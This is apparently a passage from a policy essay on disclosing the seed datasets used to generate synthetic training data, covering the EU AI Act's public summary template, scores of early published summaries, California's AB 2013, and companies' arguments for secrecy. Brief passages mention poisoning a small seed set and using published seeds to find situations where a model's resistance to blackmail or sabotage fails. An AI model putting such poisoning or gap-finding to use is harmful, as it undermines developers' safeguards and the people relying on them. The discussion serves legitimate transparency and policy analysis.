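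Releasing the data lets readers check individual examples, which they can't do from a description. *Self-Instruct* published its seeds, so anyone can find the mistake in the one about *Dr. No*. DeepSeek's supplement gives a better account of how people made and filtered a seed set than anything published with *Self-Instruct*, but readers can't use it to find wrong examples.

Companies also publish useful details in research posts, outside formal reporting. In 2026 Anthropic released the constitution that it uses to generate training data, and Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of skipping steps in one pipeline based on it. OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to a particular reward. These accounts give more detail about specific training data than the companies' scores of three and one out of twelve might suggest.

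Such posts are limited because the companies choose the subjects. OpenAI wrote about goblins after users had noticed a problem. A post about one pipeline also doesn't reveal how many others there were, or whether they had similar faults. Formal reporting could help because every company would have to answer the same questions about every model.

### The EU's public summary

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's AI Office published a six-page template for this summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three sections: general information, a list of data sources, and data processing. The data processing section covers copyright restrictions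 on data mining and the removal of illegal content.

In Section 2.5, the developer must state whether it used synthetic data, in what modality (such as text or images), and which models produced it, with separate fields for models that are on the market and models that are not. For the journey example, the developer would answer "yes", "text" and the name of the generator. The template does not require the developer to describe the seeds, who wrote them or how they were reviewed.

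Seeds that appear only in a prompt may fall outside the summary. Honovich and colleagues removed any generated example that repeated one from the prompt, so their student model never trained on the seeds. Those seeds were arguably not "content used for training". Cold-start data clearly counts as training content because the model learns from it directly. Human-written cold-start examples don't fit neatly under public datasets, crawled websites, user data or synthetic data, so a developer would probably mention them under private or other sources, if at all.

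This gap makes sense because the summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, particularly over copyright and personal data. The Act's introductory text calls for a summary that is broad in scope and not technically detailed. A list of seed questions would be of little use to an author trying to find out whether a company copied a novel. Researchers investigating why a model behaves strangely would need a different document.

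The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act did not allow enforcement until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027. If the requirement applies to DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, its summary is not due until then.

### The first published summaries

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries through search engines, AI services, developers' websites and model pages. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft without the official title, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

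They scored these five documents on 242 questions. They rated each answer sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave important questions more weight. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand it. The table shows the overall transparency grade and the scores for synthetic and other data, which the researchers graded together.

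| Model and developer | Transparency, synthetic and other data | Usefulness, synthetic and other data | Overall transparency grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 100% | Not applicable | A |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct (SpeakLeash) | 100% | 100% | B+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 100% | Not applicable | B+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 60% | 0% | B+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 9% | 0% | D |

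A high score here can mean that a developer had little to report. A developer that answers "no" to the first question about synthetic data can leave the following fields blank without losing points, which probably explains the two "not applicable" entries. Bria AI, for instance, trained its model only on licensed data. Hugging Face lost points on SmolLM3 because it mistakenly omitted the field for models on the market and put the information in the next one.

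Microsoft's document had larger problems. Several sections were missing, and Microsoft answered a question about its use of data by saying only that it obeys the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft intended the document as its official summary.

One researcher scored each document and another then checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but this is less reassuring than if they had scored the documents independently. Still, the largest findings hardly depend on fine judgements. The best-known companies had published nothing under this rule, and even a perfect answer about synthetic data would not have covered the seed datasets.

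The search took place more than six months before enforcement could begin, when companies faced no penalty for a missing summary. It is good evidence that most large companies did not comply early, but it does not show what they did once they could be fined.

### The code of practice and California's law

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the Act. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also leads the Transparency Index. When Wan and colleagues finished their paper, seven of the 13 companies they studied had signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, xAI had signed only the chapter on security, not the one on transparency. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed at all.

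The code does little to inform the public directly, because signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing all or part of the documentation they prepare. Companies that signed scored 11.2 points higher on the index than those that did not, but the code is very unlikely to be the reason, because it came out midway through the assessment and most of the difference was in subjects such as usage policies.

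California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets by January 2026. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data generation, but describing its purpose is optional. The law has no separate item for seed datasets. A summary should arguably cover a cold-start set, but a high-level description could easily merge it with the other fine-tuning data.

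### The case for secrecy

Companies often cite competition as a reason not to disclose information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic responded that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This concern is plausible for seed datasets, since a small set is easy to copy and Zhang and colleagues' experiments on variety suggest that choosing the right examples can make a large difference.

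However, competitors can often copy the results without the seeds. Shopee and SciReasoner's developers used answers from DeepSeek's models for their own cold starts, without needing the traces that DeepSeek's annotators had edited. Keeping seeds secret protects a company less if it releases its model's weights or shows the model's full reasoning.

Google gives more specific reasons. For its training data and how it acquires that data, the company cites the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. A small seed set could be an attractive target because each example has a larger effect. Recasens and colleagues simulated a malicious contributor who needed to alter only 24 examples.

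The risk of data poisoning is a good reason not to announce a source that a company will use again, such as a public website. It is a weaker reason not to describe seeds that employees wrote, because outsiders can't tamper with them. Reading a seed set after training also doesn't let anyone poison the finished model.

Google is also concerned that competitors could combine facts it discloses. It withholds figures for computing power partly because a competitor could use them with the model's architecture and a summary of its data to work out more of its approach. Seed disclosures could carry the same risk. A list of seed topics, the name of the generator and the share of examples that passed each filter might each seem harmless, but together they could show a competitor how to make a similar dataset.

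People could also use published seeds to game a model. If a seed set teaches a model to resist blackmail or sabotage, someone who reads it could look for situations it doesn't cover. Outside researchers could report these gaps, but a company can't be sure they would find them first. Publishing seeds that double as test questions creates a simpler problem, because other developers may train on them, as Caco-1.3M's developers inadvertently did with part of Omni-MATH.

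Lawsuits are another reason not to disclose training data, though companies are less likely to say so publicly. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage companies from discussing their data, and they note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Seeds that a company's own staff wrote should carry little copyright risk, but borrowed problems, and answers generated by another company's model, are more awkward to disclose.

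IBM earned every point for data, computing power and other inputs, which is the best evidence that these obstacles can be overcome. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences in disclosure come largely from companies' own choices, because others in the same industry disclose almost nothing. They also suggest that business customers want to know what risks they take on when they use a model. But IBM put the total cost of Granite 3 8B at about $10 million, so it may have had less to lose from disclosure than companies spending far more to build the most capable models.

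### Descriptions for the public and data for auditors

A developer can disclose something about its seeds without publishing all of them. The index has an indicator on how companies protect model weights from theft, where too much detail could help an attacker. Eight of the 13 companies earned the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think a description at that level of detail reduces security little or not at all.

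A company should similarly be able to publish how many seeds it has, what kind of people or which model wrote them, how reviewers checked them and which generator used them, without printing any of the examples. That would still leave out the annotators' instructions, which can be as valuable as the examples, but it would fill several gaps in DeepSeek's account. The number of annotators, for instance, is of little use to a competitor.

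The company could then show the examples themselves to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential. The EU already relies largely on private disclosure. Blankvoort and colleagues expect companies to meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents. Direct access to training data was much rarer in the 2025 index. IBM earned the point for giving a third party such access, and Writer is the only other company that could have earned it.

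Seeds suit this arrangement better than most training data because an auditor can read all of them. The auditor could compare the seeds with the company's public description, look for wrong answers and check whether the set overlaps with published tests.

The public would still have to trust the auditor, and other researchers could not repeat the work. The auditor also could not tell from the seeds alone, for example, whether a hidden preference had spread or whether another seed set would have worked better. To answer such questions, the auditor would also need the generator's identity, the trained model and the results for any rejected sets.
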